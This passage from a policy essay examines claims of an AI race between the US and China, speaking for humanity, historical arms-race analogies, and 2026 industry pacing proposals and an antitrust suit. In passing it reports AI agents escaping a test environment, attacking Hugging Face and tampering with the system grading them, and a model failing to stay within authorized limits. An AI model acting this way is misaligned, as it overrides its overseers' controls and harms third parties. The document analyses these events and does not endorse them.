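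All of these polls surveyed Americans, so they are direct evidence about an official's claim to speak for the United States. They cover only one of the countries included when a company head speaks for the democracies, and they leave out nearly everyone included when a campaigner speaks for humanity. Polling in China would help fill that gap, but the results would be hard to interpret because some people might hesitate to criticize government policy to a stranger.

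### The conflicts inside "humanity"

Nearly four in five people live outside the United States and China. Most of their countries have no frontier developer, so these countries can't slow the race by holding back and have little to offer others in return for caution. If a system escapes control, they will suffer as much as the countries that built it, but they may gain less if all goes well. In the Pew Research Center poll, 51 percent of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and only 7 percent expected AI to narrow it.

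People who speak for humanity can make it harder to hear from countries such as Kenya. Salkin quotes the journalist George Monbiot's complaint about Bono, the Irish rock singer who campaigned on behalf of poor Africans. Monbiot wrote that because world leaders saw Bono as the representative of the poor, "the poor are not invited to speak." The same could happen if governments that want humanity's view of AI hear one side from American executives and the other from American campaigners. Kenya's elected government has more authority to speak for Kenyans than either group does.

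Salkin also warns that a spokesperson may favor the stronger members of a group. She cites the historian Barbara Ransby's criticism of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, a civil rights organization whose founders focused mainly on voting and equal treatment in public places. Destitute sharecroppers were also part of the Black South, but some could barely afford bus fare even after the buses were desegregated. A spokesperson for humanity represents a much more varied group.

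Human extinction is the best case for a human "we," since it would kill everyone. But even people who all want to survive can disagree about how much risk is worth taking. Suppose that, compared with a world without advanced AI, success brings a person a gain of g and disaster brings a loss of L. If the chance of disaster is p, building AI is worthwhile for that person when

(1 − p)g > pL, which means that p < g/(g + L).

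The following numbers are invented.

| Person | Gain from success (g) | Loss from disaster (L) | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large shareholder in an AI company | 25 | 100 | 20% |
| Customer who gets cheaper services | 5 | 100 | About 5% |
| Worker who loses a career to AI | −5 | 100 | None |
| Dying patient whom AI might save | 50 | 10 | About 83% |

The shareholder, the customer and the worker would lose equally from a disaster, but of the three, only the shareholder would want to go ahead at a 10 percent risk. So sharing the danger does not by itself make a company head a fair judge of it. The dying patient would accept the greatest risk, because someone who expects to die soon would lose little time in a disaster. The table counts only each person's own interests. A patient with children might accept much less risk, and a shareholder who cared about strangers might too.

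A campaigner who says that humanity wants to wait speaks over patients who don't want to, and an executive who says that humanity will benefit speaks over workers who don't expect to. Salkin quotes the political theorist Iris Young, who wrote that no single common interest "overrides the diversity" of a group's other interests, but that representation is still necessary. A speaker can respond by making a narrower claim. For example, "Nobody wants to die in an AI disaster" is true of almost everyone, while "We want AI to slow down" is true only of people who think the added safety is worth the delay.

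People who haven't been born yet can't be asked how much risk they would accept, although extinction would prevent them from ever living. Anyone who speaks for them does so without their permission, and they can't object if the speaker misjudges what they would want. This favors neither restraint nor speed, since future people might also lose from a long delay in useful technology.

### When does a speaker need permission?

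People who warn about AI often see themselves as like someone who smells smoke in a theater and doesn't need the audience's permission to shout. They are making a claim about the danger, and what matters is whether it is true. This defense of speaking without permission works equally well for people who warn about China. It is weaker when speakers report what others want, and weaker still when they accept sacrifices on others' behalf.

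| For restraint | For racing | What the speaker needs |
|---|---|---|
| "AI could kill us all." | "China could overtake us." | Evidence of the danger |
| "We should slow down." | "We should speed up." | Good reasons |
| "Humanity wants to slow down." | "America wants to win." | Knowledge of what people think |
| "Humanity will accept later cures." | "America will accept the risk." | Authorization |

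The last row follows from Salkin's point that only an authorized representative can make concessions for a group. Campaigners and company heads are weakest here, and elected governments are strongest. In her account, formal representation includes regular ways to choose representatives and hold them to account, a clearly defined group, and written rules. An American president has all of these in relation to Americans, but humanity has no regular way to choose or dismiss a spokesperson.

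An elected government can fairly tell its critics that it has a mandate and they don't. It may even go against the polls, since officials can know things that voters don't, such as which country is ahead. An honest official would then say "I judge that we must go faster" rather than claim that the public demands it. However, the mandate covers only the country's own citizens. American voters can authorize their government to risk American lives, but an uncontrolled superintelligence would also endanger Kenyans, and neither American voters nor Chinese leaders have the authority to accept that risk for them.

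Waiting for authorization can also favor whoever is already acting. Companies are trying to build superintelligence without a global vote on whether they should. If their critics needed a mandate from eight billion people before saying "we," the companies would finish before the critics could object. Supporters of racing could similarly argue that if the United States waited for its public to agree on how to develop AI, a rival government that doesn't consult its public would move ahead.

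The reply justifies speech better than action. Other people can contradict campaigners who speak for humanity without permission, but if a company or government builds a system that escapes control, nobody can undo that. Anyone who builds such a system needs more permission than someone who objects to it, regardless of whom either claims to speak for.

Urgency is also an easy excuse for claiming to know what others want. Bush could have said that Panamanians had no time to wait. Speakers in a hurry can still do most of what Salkin asks. A campaigner can commission a poll in countries without frontier developers, and correct a journalist who introduces her as the voice of humanity. A company head can tell a Senate committee how much he stands to gain, and suggest other witnesses. An official can publish the government's estimate of the risk it is accepting on the public's behalf, so that voters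 have something specific to object to.

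## Does talk of a race help to create one?

When an American official says that China is racing to build superintelligence, the statement affects both what Americans believe about China and what Chinese officials expect Americans to do next. If each side would be careful as long as it trusted the other, such a statement can cause the race it describes, even if it was false when made.

### How a false claim can come true

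In the earlier stag hunt, mutual care is worth 3 to each side, mutual haste 2, care alone 1 and haste alone 2.5. With these payoffs, a side does better by being careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure its rival will be careful too. If A is 75 percent sure of this about B, it expects 2.5 from care and about 2.38 from haste, so it is careful.

A's officials then announce that B is racing. Suppose they would say this 90 percent of the time if it were true and 50 percent of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, A's confidence that B will be careful should fall to 62.5 percent. A's expected payoff is now 2.25 from care and about 2.31 from rushing, so A rushes, although the payoffs for each outcome haven't changed.

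B knows that it wasn't racing, but the announcement gives it more reason to expect A to rush. If B's confidence that A won't rush falls below two-thirds, B rushes too, and A's officials turn out to be right.

The effect on A depends on whether its officials would have made the claim regardless of what B was doing. If there was a 90 percent chance that they would say B is racing whether or not it was, their statement is no evidence, and A should remain 75 percent sure. B may still be alarmed if it thinks A's leaders believe the claim.

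In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever it expects the other to do, so talk that only changes expectations makes no difference to its choice. But talk can also change the payoffs by making a rival's victory seem worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, races were more dangerous when teams minded a rival's victory more.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the risks of talking about AI development as a race as well as those of an actual race, including weaker safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They suggested describing AI in ways that would encourage collaboration. But they also wrote that the race story reflected "real shifts in strategy," as companies competed for scarce researchers and China announced its ambition to lead.

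*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, disputes a narrower claim, that China is locked in a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance. He concluded that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors," as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. He still finds it plausible that AI could one day give whoever leads in it a permanent advantage, according to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). He is therefore mainly disputing claims about what China is doing now.

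Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a possible "hyperstition," a belief that becomes true because people act on it. Each country invests to protect itself, the other sees the investment as a threat, and both then have more evidence of a race. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma. Werner similarly warned that China might act first if it took talk of Western domination through AI seriously.

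### The Wall Street Game

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross tested whether a game's name alone could change how people play it. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), they had Stanford students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for small sums. They called it the "Community Game" for some pairs and the "Wall Street Game" for others, with the same rules and payments. Dormitory advisers had nominated some students as likely to cooperate and others as likely to defect.

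About two-thirds of the players cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about one-third in the Wall Street Game. The difference lasted into later rounds. The advisers' nominations didn't predict which students would cooperate. In a second experiment, Israeli flight instructors predicted how pilots would play, and the game's name again mattered far more than the instructors expected.

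Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found a similar effect in *Social Framing Effects* (2012), using a single-round game called either the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game." The effect disappeared when the players moved in turn and the second saw the first's choice, and when only one player controlled the outcome. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that the name affected what players expected of each other rather than how much they wanted to cooperate. A player who cooperates only when expecting the other to cooperate is treating the game as a stag hunt.

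Governments should be harder to sway than students because they have intelligence agencies, long experience of each other and far more at stake. In the laboratory, a neutral experimenter also gave both players the same name for the game. People who describe AI as a race often have an interest in describing it that way, and the other side may not accept the description. The experiments show that a name can matter when people have little other information, but they can't show how much it matters to the American or Chinese government.

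The failed predictions may apply better to AI development. The advisers and instructors knew the players personally and still put too much weight on character. American analysts who explain China's behavior by the nature of its government could likewise overlook how much China is responding to American policy.

### The missile gap

The United States has armed itself before against a lead its rival didn't have. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Politicians warned of a "missile gap," and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

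In September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union had deployed about four of its first long-range missiles. The United States already had more, and the Kennedy administration was expanding the American force, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

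The Soviet Union now had a real gap to close. In 1962 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his lack of long-range ones. By about 1970, the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The false alarm probably contributed to this buildup, but it wasn't the only cause, since Soviet leaders had their own military ambitions and had been humiliated in Cuba.

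Both sides had spread the story that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages," and the US Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, gave higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers than the Army and Navy did.

The comparison with AI fails at several points. Satellites can photograph a data center but can't show how capable the models inside it are, so a mistaken belief about AI could last longer. China's government has also boasted less about superintelligence than Khrushchev did about missiles. And China has advanced models, whereas most of the Soviet missiles Americans feared didn't exist.

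### The German bomb

The fear that led to the Manhattan Project was more reasonable. Scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium. But in 1942 the German army decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb. American investigators didn't find good evidence of how little Germany had achieved until late 1944, when they captured documents in Strasbourg.

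Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos because he thought that only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. In late 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its project, and he left that December. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that some colleagues stayed because of scientific curiosity, some because they hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers.

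Rotblat's departure suggests a way to test what is driving a race. If fear of a rival is the real reason, the work should slow when that fear lapses. Rotblat left when it lapsed, but almost nobody else slowed down.

Talk of a race didn't create one with Germany, because the Manhattan Project was secret and Germany never sped up in response to it. The mistaken fear of a German bomb led instead to a race with the Soviet Union, which learned of the project through spies. AI companies advertise their progress, so their rivals can see that they are in a hurry. The companies also earn money from each model, so they would have a reason to continue even if they learned that China was not trying to build superintelligence.

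The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, observes that getting the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, but that it is less clear how much getting it second mattered in the Cold War. People who compare AI to the bomb therefore need to say which kind of conflict they mean. The comparison has already influenced policy advice. *Against racing to AGI* notes that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A Chinese planner who read this could easily conclude that the race had begun.

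### What is China trying to build?

American fears of a Chinese lead grew quickly after July 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Some of the alarm may have come from translation. Lis Siegel, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that Chinese has no articles, so a phrase that some English readers took to mean "the" primary AI power could mean "a" primary one. She also described a recent analysis of a term in the plan that readers had taken to mean AGI. The term appeared deep in a passage on basic research and probably meant general-purpose models.

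Siegel calls the plan a "dreamy shopping list." Provinces and ministries carry out much of the work in plans like this, and they compete more with one another for central funds than with the United States. An ambitious target in a Chinese document is therefore weak evidence of a single, coordinated effort.

The newer documents emphasize putting AI to use. China's AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the country's most detailed plan for AI, is mainly about spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an aging population. Transformer reports that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." The phrase is cautious, and the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" than the English one is. China's main economic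 planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, have also said they want to build it. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba with Meta among the established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. Not everyone in China means the same thing by AGI. Several prominent Chinese scientists think it will require a body that can act in the physical world, rather than ever larger language models.

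Spending is harder to interpret. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. The comparison understates what China's largest companies can spend, since Alibaba promised in February 2025 to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years. American companies still spend far more, but export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, so low spending on advanced chips doesn't prove a lack of ambition.

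According to Transformer, the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as it would need to do for a state-led project to build AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that neither China nor the United States has yet imposed secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race. A secret project could exist, but one large enough to overtake the American companies would be hard to hide.

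The public evidence fits the view that China's government mainly wants AI to be widely used, while several Chinese companies also want AGI. It does not support the claim that China as a whole is racing to build superintelligence first. But the government could change its mind quickly, and it could then build on the work of companies such as Alibaba.

### What American companies asked for

American technology companies used the race with China as an argument well before ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which were photographed, included a reply to proposals to break up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies." The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, traces how similar arguments were used against antitrust and privacy laws. Transformer continues the history into 2026.

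| Who invoked China | When | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2018–2019 | No breakup, and room to develop facial recognition |
| CCIA, a lobby group for Amazon, Apple, Google and others | 2021 | Defeat of four antitrust bills |
| US Chamber of Commerce | 2022 | Changes to a federal privacy bill |
| A campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | 2024 | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests |
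| OpenAI | 2025 | More data centers, more government use of AI, and freer use of copyrighted training data |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Nvidia, which sells the chips | 2025 | Looser controls on chip exports |

The last two rows show that accepting that there is a race does not settle whether to sell chips to China. Anthropic says that selling them would help China win, while Nvidia says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world."

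After CCIA argued that the antitrust bills threatened national security, twelve former defense and intelligence officials made a similar argument in a letter. Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to large technology companies. The comparison with China was weak, because Beijing was enforcing its own antitrust laws against Alibaba and Tencent and writing new rules on personal data.

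Companies also used the story of a race to ask for government money. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts from it.

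Siegel says that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested creating the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which he then chaired. In its 2021 report, the commission called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. By May 2025, politicians of both parties had adopted the language of a race. At a hearing that month with the Republican Ted Cruz, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China." Altman, testifying at the same hearing, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down," according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

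Because of these interests, a company's statement that China is racing is poor evidence that it is. The company might well have said the same thing if China weren't racing. The interests don't show that the claim is false, however, and Werner finds in the early writings of Altman and Amodei a sincere belief that the main danger is an adversary getting there first.

The critics' case needs some discounting too. Transformer's article draws on research its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor, so it doesn't independently confirm *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which paid for some of the research centers that helped shape the chip controls the article criticizes.

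### A rivalry by any name

People who say the race is real can point to actions as well as speeches. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, and on April 30, 2026, it tightened its rules for electronics-testing laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong. Zhang (2026) describes such moves as part of a contest over who will control the next generation of AI. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled AI races," one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

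American and Chinese models are also close in performance. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one, in a ranking based on users' preferences, shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 is also its own, whether translators write "a" leader or "the" leader.

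All this establishes a rivalry, but the word "race" covers several different contests. David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, said that winning means the world runs on American technology. By that definition China is certainly competing, since it also wants its AI widely used. But competing for customers doesn't require skipping safety tests to reach superintelligence first. Getting from "China is a serious competitor" to "China will build superintelligence if we pause" requires evidence about China's aims, which chip controls and close rankings don't provide.

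Talk of a race is also hard to separate from action, because officials used it to justify the chip controls. The research firm Rhodium Group describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls push China to look for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the controls are at least as likely to have stimulated innovation in China as to have held it back. If they did stimulate it, a policy meant to win a race has sped up China's progress. Defenders of the controls can reply that China would have wanted its own chips anyway and would have advanced faster with American ones.

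A remark from July 2025 is a small sign of how American words affect debate in China. When the White House published its AI Action Plan that month, experts were meeting in Shanghai for the World AI Conference. According to Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was there, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is only one remark, reported secondhand, but it describes race talk weakening the people in China whom a cautious American would most want to succeed.

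### Telling a created race from a real one

If China does begin to sprint, both sides of this dispute will claim they were right, but some kinds of evidence could help decide between them.

| Evidence | If talk created the race | If talk described it |
|---|---|---|
| When China's effort grew | After Americans said that it was already racing | Before they said so |
| Reasons in internal Chinese documents | Fear of American domination | A plan to be first, whatever America did |
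| China's response to credible reassurance | It slows down | It keeps going |
| America's response to evidence that China isn't sprinting | It slows down | It had no such evidence to respond to |

China left AGI out of its 2025 AI+ Initiative but mentioned it in its 2026 Five-Year Plan, after years of American talk about an AGI race. The change could be a response to that talk or to the rapid progress of AI, or it could merely reflect the wider scope of a Five-Year Plan. The internal documents that might settle the question may stay closed for decades.

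Reassurance is easier to try. The United States has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes this as a sign that Washington isn't racing consistently. But selling chips is a poor test of reassurance, because it makes China more capable while making the United States look less hostile. A verifiable promise to hold off on a particular kind of training would be a better test.

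The last row of the table applies Rotblat's test to the United States. If American companies kept their pace after learning that China wasn't trying to build superintelligence, fear of China would not have been driving them. They might be racing one another or pursuing profit.

Analysts who believe that China is sprinting could also predict that the government will pool chips, that Chinese companies will stop releasing their best models openly, and that leading researchers will stop publishing. If none of this happened within a year or two, these analysts would have reason to think a sprint less likely, and if it did happen, those who call the race a fiction would have to think it more likely.

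## Can the companies and governments slow down together?

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development. According to Scientific American, the company said a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, didn't think this was "a genuine call to slow down."

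A Lawfare article quotes a similar offer from a leading developer, which expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner." A player in a stag hunt would make this offer sincerely, but one in a prisoner's dilemma might also make it, hoping to race while the others kept their word. Between July and November, the companies and the American and Chinese governments had several chances to show which of the two games they were playing.

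### A letter and an essay

"Pacing the Frontier," the employees' letter of July 28, had 1,134 signers at its launch. Fortune reported that they included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI itself backed the letter, but thezvi quotes the company as saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future." The signers' "we" included people from different companies, but the letter did not commit any of them to slow down.

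That month, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they also tried to tamper with the system grading them. The law firm Holland & Knight describes the incident in *AI Pacing Agreements*. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

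On September 12, Amodei (2026) called for an immediate slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he reached this forecast.

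Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, when signers of an open letter asked for six months without larger models. He thought researchers had nothing useful to do with the extra time, because studying the models of the time for signs of deception was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps, and the group that counts as "we" grows with each one.

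| Step | Who takes part | What would hold them to it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic first, then other frontier developers | Outsiders with employee-like access, who report what they find |
| Democratic coordination | Frontier developers in democracies | Common standards, with government support |
| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | An agreement that would be hard to verify |

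Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their replies committed them to different things. Altman promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators on the same terms. Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Hassabis called the direction correct but said "the details need working through," according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express.

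Altman's promise is some evidence for a race to the top, since a rival adopted a costly safeguard just after Anthropic did. Evaluators could also help pacing directly by exposing secret racing, which can undo pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found in December that the labs weren't giving evaluators all the access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

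Evaluators also don't slow anyone down unless they have a limit to enforce. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out in September that no company had named a model it would delay or said how much it would slow down.

### When "we" becomes evidence

On September 18, four people who pay for chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI sued the companies in the Northern District of California. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down its own work, but an agreement with its rivals to slow down together can be illegal.

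The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* say that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) explains that subscribers get less for their money on the plaintiffs' theory. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the agreement, and they hope to represent other paying subscribers nationwide.

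*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes an antitrust complaint alleging a slowdown agreement that was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." According to the complaint, Amodei's essay was the offer and his rivals' replies were the acceptance. The confirmation came when Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been cooperating for weeks. The complaint doesn't claim that the companies' safety fears are fake.

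Amodei had anticipated this problem, writing that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's answer as proof that they meant to go ahead anyway.

The plaintiffs also point to the July letter, in which the signers acknowledged intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, as the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported in *دعوى قضائية*. They treat this ordinary description of a collective action problem as evidence that the parties tried to escape it.

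The defendants can say they endorsed a goal without agreeing on a speed, a date or a model. This vagueness also makes critics doubt that the companies are slowing down at all. A more detailed agreement would do more for safety but be harder to defend in court.

Good intentions may not be a sufficient defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court held that the society couldn't justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. The law firm Holland & Knight says that a pacing agreement could look like a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing law protecting joint research only partly covers such agreements.

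Antitrust law generally assumes that customers benefit when competitors can't coordinate, as customers do in a price war. This assumption fits subscribers who want better chatbots. But subscribers would also be harmed if a rushed system escaped its developers' control, and the plaintiffs' theory of harm includes only subscribers' losses as customers.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among profit-seeking companies control its safety. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American law also generally lets competitors lobby together. A company head therefore takes much less legal risk by telling Congress "we should all slow down" than by saying it to a rival.

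Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have resisted Amodei's waiver, worrying that it would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Meanwhile, the suit continues against all four defendants. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October, Koenig (2026) reported for Law360. On November 16, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI split off. That ruling doesn't settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether it was illegal.

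### Washington and Beijing

Neither government welcomed the companies' proposal. Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax," according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, and wrote that a "strong and smart" president was the only control AI needed. Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a trojan horse," as quoted in Hindustan Times' *What exactly are the AI chiefs suddenly so worried about?*. He also told them, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop."

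Congress was divided. House Democrats wanted to cancel a recess to pass AI laws, but Speaker Johnson opposed an emergency session. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed requiring a "kill switch" in AI models.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's Global Times, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies." The newspaper had some grounds for this. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and supported limits on China's access to advanced chips.

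These limits make his second step easier and his third harder. If chip controls keep China further behind, American companies can slow down for longer without losing their lead. But China then has less reason to join an agreement that would keep it in second place.

China's government may still want a joint slowdown for its own protection. *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* (Ruwitch, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings as saying that Beijing's "worst nightmare" would be a Chinese AI model attacking a critical Chinese system. Rival governments can both have this fear even if they don't trust each other.

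On September 25, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," with another exchange due by November. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," The Express Tribune reported. In *Part 2* of his essay, Amodei praised the White House for setting up the hotline. The hotline could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

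Four days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. This "we" was wider than in September's exchange of posts, because it included Meta and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it is voluntary and has no legal force. It also covers how companies check their work, not how fast they develop AI.

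### A speed limit and a ceiling

On November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the companies again appealed for limits. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote that the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay had brought no new laws and no real enforcement. Their Axios column, which also appears in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), describes two kinds of limit.

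Anthropic wants Congress to limit the overall pace of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also asks for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on recursive self-improvement. Under the proposal, the government could block a company from training or releasing a model, and developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

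Amodei compares this wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If each generation of AI halved the time it takes to build the next, successive models would take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and in theory any number of generations could fit into one year. A 60-day wait between generations would limit this to about six a year, and a 90-day wait to four. Anthropic has already imposed a 14-day wait on itself, which would allow up to 26.

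The wait limits the number of steps but not their size, so one large jump could still get ahead of safety research. Anthropic's rule also exempts safety work, and a company would have to decide honestly which research counts as safety work. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, may also make it better at building AI.

In a memo, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They warn that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond human understanding. The limits address the danger of a single large jump, but the companies would need an agreed way to measure how much smarter than humans a system is. A waiting period would be easier to check, because inspectors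 could use a calendar and a record of which model did what.

Hassabis supported a third idea, a global pact proposed by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that would require humans to always control AI. Almost anyone could sign it, because it doesn't limit how fast AI is developed or how capable it can become.

Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable." He argues that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and that AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." The first "we" has to mean the democracies or their governments, because Anthropic cannot stop a state from building AI. The second means Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped because it thought AI was unsafe, authoritarian states could still build it, so his first reason for not pausing would remain.

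Zvi reads the first reason as an objection to pausing while China continues. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included everyone. An answer would show whether the obstacle is a lack of trust, which an agreement could remove, or a preference for building AI even if everyone else would stop.

### What the companies did

Until November, the clearest pauses followed accidents. OpenAI had stopped training its latest model for a little over two weeks in the summer. In late September, it paused training a second time after its agents again escaped from a test environment, and it then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests, as Reuters reported. A company that cares only about its own customers and reputation might do the same. So these pauses show that the companies will stop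 when their own systems misbehave, but not that they will give up a competitive advantage for a common slowdown.

Anthropic's latest delay is better evidence. The company postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up half its lead. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

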